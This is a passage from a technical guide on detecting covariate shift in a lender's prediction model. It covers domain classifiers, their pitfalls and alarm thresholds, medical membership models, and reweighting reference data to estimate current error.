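The test can give a false positive when the classifier has learned something other than a change in the inputs. The most basic mistake is to score the classifier on its own training cases, which Chen and Lei call "double dipping". A random forest can memorise these cases and label nearly all of them correctly even if the labels are random.

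Another common mistake is to leave a date or record number among the inputs. Every current application has a later date than every reference application, so the classifier reaches 100% accuracy without learning anything about the applicants. Other columns can reveal the period less obviously, such as a customer number that rises with each new account, the version of the application form, or a central bank interest rate that stays fixed for months. The lender should start with only the inputs that the deployed model uses. If the model uses such a column, the change is real, but the two periods may share no values of that input, which causes problems when the lender calculates weights.

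Identifiers can also spoil tests that examine one column at a time. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) used a table of 137.5 million rows from the Turkish online retailer Trendyol and added a simulated outcome whose relationship to the inputs changed partway through. One test, which looked for the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions in any column, raised an alarm in every window of data, including all those before the simulated change. Two identifier columns, one with about 5.9 million distinct values, showed a gap of about 0.20 whether or not anything had changed, while the column that did change showed a gap of about 0.06. The researchers had taken the first rows of each table rather than a random sample, and they can't yet say whether this or the identifiers themselves caused the problem. They recommend matching the sampling or removing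 the identifiers.

Customers with more than one loan can bias the classifier's accuracy in either direction. Suppose a borrower took out four loans in the current period, and the random split puts two in the training set and two in the test set. The classifier can learn that this borrower's combination of birth date, postcode and occupation belongs to the current period, and use it to classify the two test loans correctly. This raises its accuracy even if the population of borrowers hasn't changed. If a customer instead has one loan in each period, with the reference loan in the training set and the current loan in the test set, the classifier tends to label the current loan as a reference loan. Such errors can push accuracy below 50% and hide a real change. The lender should therefore put all of a customer's loans on the same side of the split.

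Related cases reduce the effective size of the test set. If 1,000 test loans belong to 250 borrowers with four nearly identical loans each, the classifier gets all four right or all four wrong. The accuracy then varies as much as it would with 250 independent cases, so the 5% cut-off should be 0.552. Using 0.526, the cut-off for 1,000 independent cases, would raise a false alarm about 21% of the time. Testing one loan per borrower prevents these extra false alarms.

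Cases close together in time can resemble each other (autocorrelation). For example, a week of heavy advertising may bring in many similar applicants. If some of them are in the training set and others in the test set, the classifier can recognise that week rather than a lasting change. The remedy is to keep whole weeks or months together, both in the split and in the shuffles of a permutation test. With a short history, this leaves few possible shuffles. If each period has three months, there are only 20 ways to divide the six months into two groups of three, so the smallest possible p-value is 5%.

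### Comparing the reference data with themselves

The lender can expose most of these errors by splitting the reference data into two groups and running the full procedure with one group treated as current data. Any signal must then come from the procedure or from ordinary variation within the reference period. How the lender splits the data determines which errors show up.

| Division of the reference data | What a result above chance suggests |
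|---|---|
| Individual cases at random | Scoring on training cases, or a cut-off that is too low |
| Whole customers at random | The same customers in the training and test sets |
| Whole weeks at random | Similar cases from the same week in the training and test sets |
| Earlier half against later half | Dates or record numbers among the inputs, or a real change within the reference period |

A random division of individual cases is the usual choice, but it would not reveal a date column, because both groups would cover the same range of dates. It would not reveal the problem with repeated customers either, because each customer's loans would be scattered across both groups. The lender needs the other divisions to find those errors.

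Repeating the comparison also shows whether the cut-off is right. At the 5% level, about five of 100 random divisions should give a false alarm. Pullu and colleagues tested a fixed distance as the cut-off in 60 comparisons with no shift, and it gave false alarms in 50% to 100% of them, depending on the sample size.

A cut-off can also be too strict. In *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021) set cut-offs using 100 random divisions of each dataset. One of their tests compared the predicted probability of each class separately and lowered the significance level to allow for the number of classes. With two classes, the probabilities add up to one, so the second comparison repeats the first and the correction is unnecessary. The standard cut-off was a p-value of 0.025, but in the random divisions, a cut-off of 0.089 on average was enough to keep false alarms at 5%.

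An alarm within the reference period is sometimes correct. In the Trendyol data, one window before the simulated change produced a test statistic about 20 times the usual level. The researchers confirmed that their simulation had not altered that window. Its product collections were 19% larger than average and differed on every other measure they checked, although the windows on either side were normal. A lender that finds such variation between ordinary months should expect a similar amount between the reference and current periods, even if nothing important has happened.

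### Domain classifiers against other tests

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared the domain classifier with several alternatives on two sets of small images, MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's photographs. They simulated ten kinds of shift, including added noise, rotated images and missing classes. For most of these, they varied the strength of the shift or the share of images affected. For the domain classifier, they trained a large neural network on half the data and tested its accuracy on the other half.

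One alternative used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare the deployed model's predicted probabilities for each class between the two periods. Another made the same comparison for each pixel. The table gives the share of simulated shifts that each method detected.

| Current images | Domain classifier | Deployed model's outputs | Individual pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 19% | 3% |
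| 100 | 21% | 47% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 70% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 67% | 79% | 72% |

The test on the model's outputs found as many shifts with 100 images as the domain classifier found with several hundred. This is probably because the deployed model had already learned which features matter from at least 40,000 images, while the domain classifier had to learn from half of a small sample. No method found every shift, and even with 10,000 images, the output test detected faint noise only 10% of the time.

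The original division of MNIST into training and test images, which is supposed to be random, also triggered an alarm. The images that the domain classifier found most distinctive were often sixes. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right than those in the test set, a real difference that did not harm the model's performance.

On tables of data, the ranking was different. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt simulated ten kinds of shift on 21 datasets, with a random forest as the domain classifier. With 1,000 cases it gave the right answer 66% of the time, against 54% for the deployed model's outputs and 69% for tests on each input separately. The overall figures conceal large differences between kinds of shift:

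| Simulated shift, 1,000 cases | Domain classifier | Deployed model's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Slight noise in the inputs | 100% | 74% |
| Selection of cases close to the minority class | 100% | 44% |
| Removal of 25% or 40% of the largest class | 0% | 23% |

The last row is a label shift, which may change the distribution of every input only slightly, so the domain classifier can miss it. The deployed model's outputs combine these slight changes into a single score designed to separate defaulters from repayers. Testing these outputs works less well if the model is poor. In an experiment, replacing some of the model's predictions with random ones reduced the test's power.

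The most accurate method in this study combined the test on outputs with the tests on individual inputs, using cut-offs from the 100 random divisions, and was right 75% of the time with 1,000 cases. This suggests that the lender should run a test on the model's scores alongside the domain classifier, since the scores are already on file. If the lender accepts an alarm from either test, halving the significance level of each to 2.5% keeps the total risk of a false alarm at or below 5%.

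Pullu and colleagues more recently confirmed part of the earlier results. They repeated three of the tests from *Failing Loudly*, but not the domain classifier or the test on model outputs, and their detection rates differed from the published ones by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) examines the same statistical test in different software libraries, because implementation details may affect its speed and detection rate. A lender that changes its monitoring software should therefore compare the reference data with itself again.

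### Testing the inputs continuously

A lender may want to test the inputs every day while it waits for outcomes. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor that compares a classifier's most recent scores with a fixed set of reference scores as new scores arrive. Repeating an ordinary test as data arrive raises the number of false alarms, as repeated performance checks do. *Advanced Tutorial* (2025) notes that tests designed for a single batch do not allow an analyst to keep collecting data and testing.

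Sequential tests solve this by treating the evidence as winnings from a fair bet. Suppose cases arrive in a stream that mixes the two periods equally. The analyst starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, before each case, bets a fifth of the current stake that the domain classifier will identify the case's period correctly. A correct prediction multiplies the stake by 1.2, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.8. If the inputs have not changed, the classifier is right half the time, so the average multiplier is 1 and the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The analyst can therefore check after every case and stop when the stake reaches 20, while keeping the risk of a false alarm over the whole period to at most 5%. In case A, where the best classifier is right 65% of the time, the stake would typically reach 20 after about 75 cases.

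In *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (2023), the classifier learns as the data arrive. The method uses each case first for a bet and then for training, so the analyst does not need a separate test set. *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2022) multiplies the evidence from successive samples, so an analyst can continue testing after an inconclusive result. If three months of new data multiply the stake by 2.5, 3 and 3, the combined factor is 22.5 and the test raises an alarm, although no single month would have been enough.

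Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, reduce each new case to a single number, such as a risk score, and bet on where it will rank among the cases in a fixed reference sample. An older approach adds every new case to the reference sample, so after a change the sample fills up with changed cases and the difference becomes harder to see.

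Reusing the same reference cases affects the odds. Three reference scores leave four possible positions for a new score, and each has a probability of 1/4. If the first new score is higher than all three, the probability that the second one will be too rises to 2/5, because the first result suggests that the top position covers a wide range of scores. In general, the probability of position j for the t-th new case is

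(1 + number of earlier new cases in position j) / (n + t),

where n is the number of reference cases. Kuang and Xia use these probabilities to keep the bets fair.

One test of the method used severely corrupted photographs, with an image classifier's uncertainty as the score. The method detected 80% of the corruptions within 28 new images when it had 20 reference images, and within 20 new images when it had 50. This version bets on scores being generally higher or lower than before, so it almost never detected changes that spread the scores out symmetrically. A second version, which bets on the scores' distance from the middle, did detect them, and averaging the two versions covers both kinds of change.

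A small reference sample limits how reliably any such test can detect a change, however long it runs. Kuang and Xia prove this for all methods that control false alarms without assuming a particular distribution. For a normally distributed score whose average has moved by 0.15 standard deviations, their formula puts the chance of detection at no more than 44% with 100 reference cases and 99.9% with 1,000. Unlimited new data would reveal the current distribution exactly, but would tell the lender nothing more about the old one. The guarantee against false alarms assumes independent cases, so a lender with repeat customers should enter each customer only once.

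## What the domain AUC does and does not show

A significant test result shows that the inputs changed, but not by how much. The size of the change is usually measured by the domain AUC, which is the share of random pairs of one current and one reference case in which the classifier scores the current case higher, with ties counting as half.

### What the number measures

Suppose employment type is the invented lender's only input. In case A, the self-employed share rose from 20% to 50%, so the domain classifier gives every self-employed applicant a higher score than every salaried one. Drawing one applicant from each period at random has these possible results:

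| Current applicant | Reference applicant | Probability | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | Salaried | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 1 |
| Same type as the reference applicant | Same type as the current applicant | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50 | ½ |
| Salaried | Self-employed | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0 |

The domain AUC is therefore 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. Case C has the same mix and domain AUC, although its model has also decayed. In case B, the mix did not change and the domain AUC is 0.50, but the error rate rose by the same six points as in case A.

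The domain AUC also does not show whether a shift raises or lowers the model's error. The lender's error would have risen from 14% to 18% if the self-employed share of applicants had grown to 40%, and fallen to 10% if the self-employed had stopped applying, but the domain AUC would be 0.60 in both cases.

With a single yes-or-no input, the domain AUC is ½ + d/2, where d is the change in the group's share. With more inputs, d becomes the smallest share of cases that would have to change to turn one mix into the other. An article by NannyML, which makes monitoring software, calculates it by adding up the absolute changes in the share of each kind of input and halving the total. For the best possible domain classifier, d is never larger than 2 × AUC − 1, which limits how much a change in mix can do to the average error:

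change in average error due to the mix ≤ (2 × AUC − 1) × (highest conditional error − lowest conditional error)

In case A the limit is 0.30 × (30% − 10%) = 6 points, exactly the rise that occurred. With more inputs the actual effect is usually well below the limit. A real domain classifier may also miss part of the shift, which makes both its AUC and the limit too low. The formula places no limit on concept shift.

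### Significance and size

An accuracy of 0.503 is statistically significant with 100,000 test cases, but it would correspond to a rise in the lender's self-employed share from only 20% to 20.6%. The average error would then rise from 14% to 14.12%, which is too little to justify retraining the model.

In a small sample, a large domain AUC may be due to chance. With 20 test cases from each period, it has to exceed about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. The lender should therefore report the domain AUC with a confidence interval. For a value of 0.65 from 500 test cases per period, the interval runs from roughly 0.62 to 0.68.

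### Default alarm thresholds

Monitoring tools often use the domain AUC to trigger an alarm, but their default thresholds differ. NannyML raises an alarm when the cross-validated AUC for a batch of data is above 0.65 or below 0.45 (Nuyttens and Perrakis, *Source code for nannyml.drift.multivariate.domain_classifier.calculator*). The Evidently library uses a threshold of 0.55 for text if there are more than 1,000 reference cases. For tabular data, it tests each column separately, without a domain classifier. Deepchecks converts the AUC to 2 × AUC − 1, so that 0 means no detectable difference, and its default limit for a whole table is 0.25, equivalent to an AUC of 0.625.

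The table shows how far the lender's mix would have to move from 80/20 to reach each threshold, and what the error rate would then be if the error within each group stayed the same.

| Tool | Domain AUC at the threshold | Self-employed share | Lender's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidently (text only) | 0.55 | 30% | 16% |
| Deepchecks | 0.625 | 45% | 19% |
| Nuyttens and Perrakis (NannyML) | 0.65 | 50% | 20% |

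Case A falls exactly on NannyML's threshold. Whether a six-point rise in the error rate set off the alarm would depend on sampling noise.

Little evidence supports these numbers. NannyML's source code contains no explanation for its limits. DataEval's *Multi-Variate Domain Classifier* describes an AUC above 0.65 as significant drift and one below 0.45 as a possible data quality problem. These limits match NannyML's, probably because DataEval adapted its threshold code from NannyML's. However, DataEval uses 0.55 by default when it compares a whole dataset at once. The Deepchecks tutorial *Multivariate Drift* replaces the library's default limit with 0.1, equivalent to an AUC of 0.55. Deepchecks acknowledges that, among measures that compare one column at a time, only the population stability index has a common industry standard.

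Other defaults have a statistical basis. For reference sets of up to 1,000 cases, Evidently simulates 1,000 random classifiers and raises an alarm if the real AUC exceeds 95% of theirs. A similar detector, documented in Seldon's *Classifier*, uses a p-value. These rules limit false alarms due to chance, but they do not test whether the change is large enough to matter.

Evidently's choice between the two rules depends on the size of the reference set, so a small current sample can still cause false alarms. If the classifier's test set holds 2,000 reference texts and only 50 current ones, the AUC will exceed 0.55 about 11% of the time even when nothing has changed.

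A fixed threshold on the domain AUC can be hard to interpret. A NannyML tutorial uses hourly air-quality readings from an Italian city, split into batches of 1,000, with the first half as reference data. The AUC crossed the threshold even within the reference data. The tutorial attributes this to the method's sensitivity to minor fluctuations, but each batch covers only about six weeks, so the classifier may have detected a real change of season.

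The tutorial then raises the batch size to 10,000, and the alarm stops. This probably proves nothing, because the reference set has fewer than 4,700 readings. NannyML's code labels one batch as current and compares it with the rest of the reference data. When a batch contains all the reference data, there is nothing left to compare it with, so the code sets the AUC to 0.5.

The lender can work out a more meaningful threshold from its own error rates. If it can accept a two-point rise in error from a change in mix, and its conditional errors span 20 points, the formula above gives 2 × AUC − 1 = 2/20, or an AUC of 0.55. A lender whose errors span only five points could set the threshold at 0.70. Both figures assume that the lender knows which groups have the highest and lowest error. The threshold should also be higher than the domain AUC between ordinary months of the reference period.

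An AUC well below 0.5 points to a flaw in the procedure, such as the repeated customers described earlier, rather than to a change in the inputs.

### Harmless and harmful shifts

In the same NannyML article, the share of a lender's applicants with low incomes falls from 30% to 10%, while the medium-income share rises from 50% to 70% and the high-income share stays at 20%. The groups' default rates remain 30%, 10% and 5%, respectively. The best domain classifier would have an AUC of 0.62, which would trigger an alarm set at 0.55. A model that estimates these default rates correctly, and predicts default only when the risk exceeds 50%, would predict that everyone repays. Its error rate therefore equals the overall default rate, which falls from 15% to 11%.

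The model's own AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.63, although the article concludes that it improves along with most other common measures. More applicants now share the same medium income and the same predicted risk, so the model cannot rank them. This shift harms a lender that relies on the ranking but not one that counts errors.

A high domain AUC can also come from an input unrelated to the model's errors. Suppose every reference applicant applied on paper and every current one applied by phone. If the application channel is among the inputs, the domain AUC is 1. But the error rate will not change if the model gives the channel no weight and the channel is unrelated to who defaults.

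A shift in an input can change a model's error rate even if the model ignores that input. Suppose the model gives no weight to region, and among the applicants it classifies as safe, 5% default in the north and 15% in the south. If the southern share of these applicants rises from 20% to 80%, their overall default rate rises from 7% to 13%, even though the model's predictions are unchanged. To judge a shift, the lender has to know whether the conditional error varies with the input that changed.

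Data can shift substantially without reducing a model's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues used photographs of 100 objects on a turntable, with angles from 0° to 175° as reference data and from 180° to 355° as current data. Their tests detected the difference, but the accuracy of the model that identified the objects did not fall.

Conversely, the average error can rise while the domain AUC stays low if a small group with a very high error rate grows. Suppose another lender's model misclassifies 90% of applicants from one trade and 10% of everyone else. If the trade's share rises from 1% to 5%, the average error rises from 10.8% to 14%, but the domain AUC is only 0.52, below every default threshold in the table.

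### Finding the inputs and cases that matter

After an alarm, the lender can check which inputs the domain classifier relied on. A common method is permutation importance, which shuffles one column of the test data at a time and records how far the domain AUC falls. The Deepchecks tutorial demonstrates this on census data in which about a third of the people are women. It builds a shifted sample from 5,000 random records and 5,000 records of women, so that women make up about two thirds. An older version of the tutorial reports a domain AUC of 0.67 and ranks sex as the most important input. Raising the share of women from one third to two thirds gives an AUC of 0.67 on its own, so sex accounts for the whole result.

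Permutation importance can be misleading when inputs overlap. If the lender records both employment type and employer's name, and the name is blank for the self-employed, the classifier can identify the self-employed from either column. Shuffling only one column may then have little effect, so both may seem unimportant.

These rankings identify inputs that moved, but not whether those inputs affect the model's errors. The lender can check this without current labels by comparing the model's reference error across the values of the highest-ranked inputs. In case A, employment type would rank first, and the reference errors of 10% and 30% would show that the change matters.

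Rabanser and colleagues propose ranking the current cases by the domain classifier's confidence that they are current, obtaining the true labels of those at the top, and calculating the deployed model's accuracy on them. They consider the shift harmful if this accuracy is low. In their image experiments, a good approximation of current accuracy required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the sample, or 10 to 100 labels for 10,000 images. With 100 labels and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the estimate is still four percentage points.

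The most "current" cases may also be unrepresentative. In case A they would all be self-employed, and the model misclassifies 30% of them, compared with 20% of all current applicants. The check would correctly flag the shift as harmful but overstate its effect. It would also flag case C, where the model misclassifies 38% of this group, without showing that part of the problem is decay. To distinguish decay from shift, the lender can calculate the error rate for reference cases with equally high domain scores. That rate is 30%, so the model has become eight percentage points worse on this group in case C and no worse in case A.

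Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that having someone who can supply correct labels on demand is a strong assumption. This assumption does not hold for new loans.

Once outcomes are available, the lender can test for harm directly by comparing the error rate with a tolerance, as it did when confirming the drop. This test would not raise an alarm if the mix moved to 90/10, because that shift lowers the error, even though the domain AUC is 0.55. With a tolerance of two points and 2,000 current loans, the test would raise an alarm in both case A and case B, so it would not distinguish between them.

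Before outcomes arrive, the lender can use the model's predicted probabilities to forecast its error rate. If the model predicts the more likely outcome for each applicant and its probabilities are accurate, an applicant with a 30% predicted risk of default has a 30% chance of being misclassified. Averaging these chances over all current applicants would give 20% in case A. In case B the forecast would stay at 14%, because the applicants and their predicted risks are the same as before.

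### Membership models in medicine

Medical researchers use a classifier much like the domain classifier when they test a prediction model on patients from another hospital or study. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, call it a membership model. It is a logistic regression that predicts whether a patient belongs to the sample used to develop the prediction model or the one used to validate it. Its AUC, also called the c-statistic, measures how different the two samples are.

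The membership model includes the outcome as well as the inputs, so its AUC can rise even when the inputs have not changed. If the inputs are identical in two periods but the default rate rises from 10% to 20% for every kind of applicant, a domain classifier has an AUC of 0.50 and a membership model has an AUC of 0.55. Adding the outcome cannot improve the best possible classifier if P(Y | X) has not changed, so a reliable improvement is evidence of concept shift.

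Debray and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg. They developed the model on 1,295 patients and tested it on three other samples. The last column compares the actual odds of thrombosis with the predicted odds.

| Sample | Membership c-statistic | Prediction model's c-statistic | Actual odds against predicted odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | – | 0.79 | Equal |
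| Validation 1 | 0.56 | 0.76 | About 40% lower |
| Validation 2 | 0.71 | 0.82 | About 5% lower |
| Validation 3 | 0.68 | 0.85 | About 90% higher |

The model ranked patients slightly worse in the sample that most resembled the development data, and better in the two that differed more. Predicted risks were more spread out in those two samples, which made high-risk and low-risk patients easier to tell apart. A low membership c-statistic also does not guarantee accurate probabilities. Patients in the first validation sample had similar inputs to those in the development sample, but 16% had thrombosis, compared with 22% in the development sample, and the predicted risks were too high. Debray and colleagues warn that the result depends on which variables the membership model includes, and that the membership model may overfit. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Predicting prolonged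 work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders*.

*Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* (de Winkel, Maas and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger comparison, using data from 14 studies covering 11,931 patients with a type of brain haemorrhage. Each study in turn served as the validation sample for a model developed on the other 13. In most of them, the membership c-statistic was above 0.70 and the prediction model still ranked patients reasonably well. In the most distinctive study, the membership c-statistic was 0.93 and the prediction model's c-statistic was 0.74.

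De Winkel and colleagues name one exception, a study from Leeds. Its patients were relatively similar to the others, with a membership c-statistic of 0.69, but the prediction model's c-statistic was only 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.79). The study had just 117 patients, so the poor result could be due to chance.

Their results show a clearer failure in a trial called IMASH, where the prediction model's c-statistic was 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.59), barely better than guessing. The membership c-statistic was 0.79. Across all 14 studies, the correlation between the two c-statistics is about 0.01. Fourteen studies are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but these results give no reason to expect worse ranking wherever the samples differ more.

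The poor results in IMASH are more likely to have come from wrong predicted risks or faults in the data than from the mix of patients. De Winkel and colleagues attribute the poor results in both IMASH and Leeds to the mix, but they also calculated a model-based c-statistic, which estimates how well the model would rank a study's patients if its predicted risks were correct. This was 0.78 in IMASH, so the patients there were not unusually hard to rank. IMASH had not recorded aneurysm size or location, two of the model's six inputs, although another study without them had a c-statistic of 0.72.

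### A domain AUC of 0.644 for identical inputs

Wang reports two simulations of the domain-classifier step. In one, the share of a high-risk group rises from 35% to 75%, and the domain AUC is 0.772. In the other, the inputs have the same distribution in both periods by construction, but the model gets worse at separating good borrowers from bad ones. The domain AUC there is 0.644, which Wang describes as "close to the uninformative baseline".

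On held-out data, an AUC of 0.644 would be far above the 0.5 baseline unless the sample was tiny. Chance alone would produce a value this high about 6% of the time with 20 cases from each period, but with 500 from each, it would be almost eight standard deviations above 0.5. An AUC of 0.644 would also set off Deepchecks' default alarm, even though the inputs had not changed.

Wang does not state the sample size, the type of classifier or whether the AUC comes from held-out cases. The AUC most likely comes from the classifier's own training cases, which would inflate it. The other simulation supports this inference. If only the group's share changed, a classifier given every borrower's group would have an AUC of ½ + 0.40/2 = 0.70. No other input could improve on that, because borrowers within each group are the same as before. The reported AUC of 0.772 is also higher than a large held-out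 sample should produce.

Wang diagnoses the two portfolios from the reweighted reference KS, not from these values. In the first simulation, the reweighted KS was 20.7%, close to the current 21.5%. In the second, it was 75.4%, almost the same as the original 74.6% and far above the current 27.3%. A lender that used the domain AUC to decide whether to reweight could be misled by the same error into seeing a shift in the inputs where there was none.

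## Recomputing the old performance on the new mix of cases

To find out how a change in the inputs affected the model's errors, the lender reweights the reference cases to match the current mix, as it did with the segments. With dozens of inputs, hardly any two applicants match exactly, so the lender needs a weight for each applicant, which it can get from the domain classifier.

### Why weighting works

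The derivation takes three lines, with e(x) as the conditional error in each period:

current error = sum over x of P_cur(x) × e_cur(x)

= sum over x of P_cur(x) × e_ref(x)

= sum over x of P_ref(x) × w(x) × e_ref(x), where w(x) = P_cur(x) / P_ref(x)

The result is the average loss over the reference cases, with each case's loss multiplied by its importance weight, w(x). Replacing e_cur with e_ref is valid if P(Y | X) and the served model have not changed. Dividing by P_ref(x) is possible only if every kind of current applicant also occurs in the reference data. The reference data can include kinds of applicant that no longer appear, because they get a weight of zero.

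*Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) starts from the ratio of the two joint distributions of inputs and outcomes. Estimating that ratio would require current labels, but if P(Y | X) is the same in both periods, it cancels, leaving only the ratio of the input distributions. Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, point out that the deployed model does not have to be correct, because the weights apply to the errors it actually made.

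Weighting changes the result only if some input is related to the model's errors and its values have become more or less common. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (2021) calls such an input a "prediction error modifier" and illustrates it with artificial data. The outcome was harder to predict at larger values of the input, and these were more common in the new population, so the mean squared error was 0.74 there, compared with 0.47 in the original one. For the invented lender, employment type is such an input.

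The method goes back to Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), Shimodaira used the weights to train models and proposed raising them to a power between 0 and 1 to make training more stable. Medical researchers still weight training data in a similar way, for example in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*. To tell covariate shift from model decay, the lender leaves the model unchanged and weights only the evaluation cases.

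### Weights from the domain classifier

The likelihood ratio in the earlier test based on classifier probabilities is also the importance weight. The domain classifier's odds, p(x) / (1 − p(x)), estimate the number of current cases per reference case with input x, so correcting them for the two sample sizes, n_ref and n_cur, gives the weight:

w(x) = [ p(x) / (1 − p(x)) ] × ( n_ref / n_cur )

Suppose the lender in case A has 8,000 reference loans, 6,400 of them to salaried borrowers, and 2,000 current loans, 1,000 of them to salaried borrowers. The odds that a salaried borrower comes from the current data are 1,000/6,400, or 0.156, and multiplying by 8,000/2,000 gives a weight of 0.625. For the self-employed, the odds are 1,000/1,600, or 0.625, and the same multiplication gives a weight of 2.5. The segment shares gave the same two weights.

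*Stop Blaming the Data*, a practical guide from Medial EarlySign, which develops medical prediction models, gives the odds alone as the weight. This is correct only when the two samples are the same size. In the example, every weight would be a quarter of the correct size. If the lender added up the weighted errors and divided by 8,000, it would get an error rate of 5% instead of 20%. Dividing by the sum of the weights cancels out the factor of four.

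Publications differ on which sample they label 1, which can also cause mistakes. Morrison and colleagues label the reference population 1, so their odds are (1 − p) / p. A lender that copied this formula but labelled the current cases 1 would give the salaried borrowers more weight and the self-employed less. In case A, the reweighted error would fall to about 11% instead of rising to 20%.

### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

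The domain AUC depends only on the order of the classifier's probabilities, but the weights are calculated from their values, so the probabilities have to be calibrated. This means that about 70% of the cases with a probability of 0.7 are current. With equal samples in case A, the correct probabilities are 0.385 for salaried borrowers and 0.714 for the self-employed. The table compares these with the probabilities from two classifiers that rank the borrowers in the same order.

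| Domain classifier | Probability, salaried | Probability, self-employed | Domain AUC | Reweighted reference error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.385 | 0.714 | 0.65 | 20% |
| Overconfident | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 28% |
| Underconfident | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 15.4% |

The current error in case A is 20%. The overconfident classifier would make the model seem to have improved by eight points, and the underconfident one would make it seem to have decayed by almost five points.

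To calibrate the classifier, the lender can fit a simple curve that converts each raw score into the share of current cases observed at that score. The lender needs to fit the curve on cases that the classifier did not train on, because a flexible classifier is usually overconfident about its training data.

Besides being calibrated, the classifier has to find the differences between the samples that affect the error. With samples of equal size, a classifier that gives every applicant a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but all its weights are 1, so the reweighted error stays at 14%. In a simulation in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination* (2023), weights of this kind gave unbiased results only when the classifier was flexible enough to allow for non-linear effects and the two samples overlapped.

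### Which variables to include

The domain classifier should use the deployed model's inputs, but it may need other variables too. In the earlier example of a model that ignores region, the default rate among applicants it classified as safe rose from 7% to 13% because the southern share grew from 20% to 80%. If the domain classifier also ignores region, the reweighted default rate stays at 7%, and the rise looks like decay. If it includes region, the weights are 0.25 for the north and 4 for the south, and the reweighted rate is 13%.

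Morrison and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing the variables used for weighting from the smaller set used by the prediction model. The lender should consider any variable that it recorded the same way in both periods and that may be related to the model's errors. It must leave out dates, record numbers and the outcome, since weighting on the outcome would hide part of the change in P(Y | X) that the diagnosis is supposed to find. Including everything else in the database is not a safe default, because each additional variable makes it harder to find reference cases that resemble the current ones.

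### Error rate, AUC and KS

For the invented lender, the classifier's weights equal the segment weights, so the error-rate results are the same as before. The change in mix accounts for all of the rise in case A, none of it in case B, and six of the ten points in case C.

The AUC compares each defaulter with each repayer, so the weight of each pair is the product of the two cases' weights. The reweighted AUC is the weighted share of pairs in which the defaulter has the higher predicted risk, with ties counting as half. For KS, the lender uses the new weights in the same way as the segment weights. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) also adapts sensitivity, specificity and the choice of a cut-off to a target population.

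The same shift can affect these measures in opposite ways. Suppose the lender's model correctly gives each salaried applicant a 10% risk of default and each self-employed applicant a 30% risk. Both risks are below 50%, so the model predicts that everyone will repay, and its error rates for the two groups are 10% and 30%, as in the example.

| Measure | Reference mix (80/20) | Reweighted to case A (50/50) |
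|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 14% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.633 | 0.656 |
| KS | 26.6% | 31.3% |

The new mix raises the error rate but makes defaulters easier to rank above repayers, so it could not have explained a fall in this lender's KS. The lender therefore has to recalculate the same measure that triggered the investigation.

### The procedure

1. Take labelled reference cases that the deployed model did not train on, and keep its original predictions for them.
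2. Pool their inputs with the current inputs and label each case by period.
3. Use cross-fitting, with all of a customer's loans in the same group, to get a domain-classifier prediction for every case.
4. Calibrate the probabilities on cases that the classifier did not train on.
5. Convert each reference case's probability into a weight, correcting for the two sample sizes.
6. Calculate the weighted error, the sum of weight × loss divided by the sum of the weights, or the weighted AUC or KS.
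7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 on many bootstrap samples to obtain a confidence interval.

Cross-fitting matters more here than in the test for a shift, because a classifier that has memorised its training cases would give almost every reference case a probability near 0. The weights would then mostly reflect how well the classifier had memorised each case.

The bootstrap should draw new samples from both periods and refit the domain classifier each time, because the weights are estimates too. According to Medial EarlySign's guide, a bootstrap is safe as long as the resampling takes the weights into account, but this omits the uncertainty in the weights. In case A, with 2,000 reference loans and only 100 current ones, the standard error of the reweighted error rate is about 1.6 points, whereas a bootstrap with fixed weights would give 1.2. A bootstrap sample contains many cases more than once, so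 all copies of a case must go into the same group in step 3.

Even a full bootstrap may give a misleading interval. Morrison and colleagues explain that the usual confidence intervals for a weighted estimate require the estimated odds to approach the true odds quickly as the sample grows. Odds estimated by flexible machine-learning classifiers generally approach them too slowly. A few very large weights can also make the estimate unstable.

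### Adding a model of the errors

Morrison and colleagues reduce the dependence on the domain classifier by adding an error model, which predicts the deployed model's loss from the inputs. The lender trains it on the reference data and applies it to the current inputs. The error model can also replace weighting. In case A, it would predict an error of 10% for each salaried applicant and 30% for each self-employed one, which averages 20%.

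The combined estimate is

average of h(x) over current cases + average of w(x) × ( loss − h(x) ) over reference cases,

where h(x) is the error model's prediction. Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust, because it approaches the right answer as the samples grow if either the weights or the error model is correct.

| Case A | Average prediction | Weighted correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
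| Error model correct, all weights wrongly 1 | 20% | 0 points | 20% |
| Error model predicts 14% for everyone, weights correct | 14% | 6 points | 20% |
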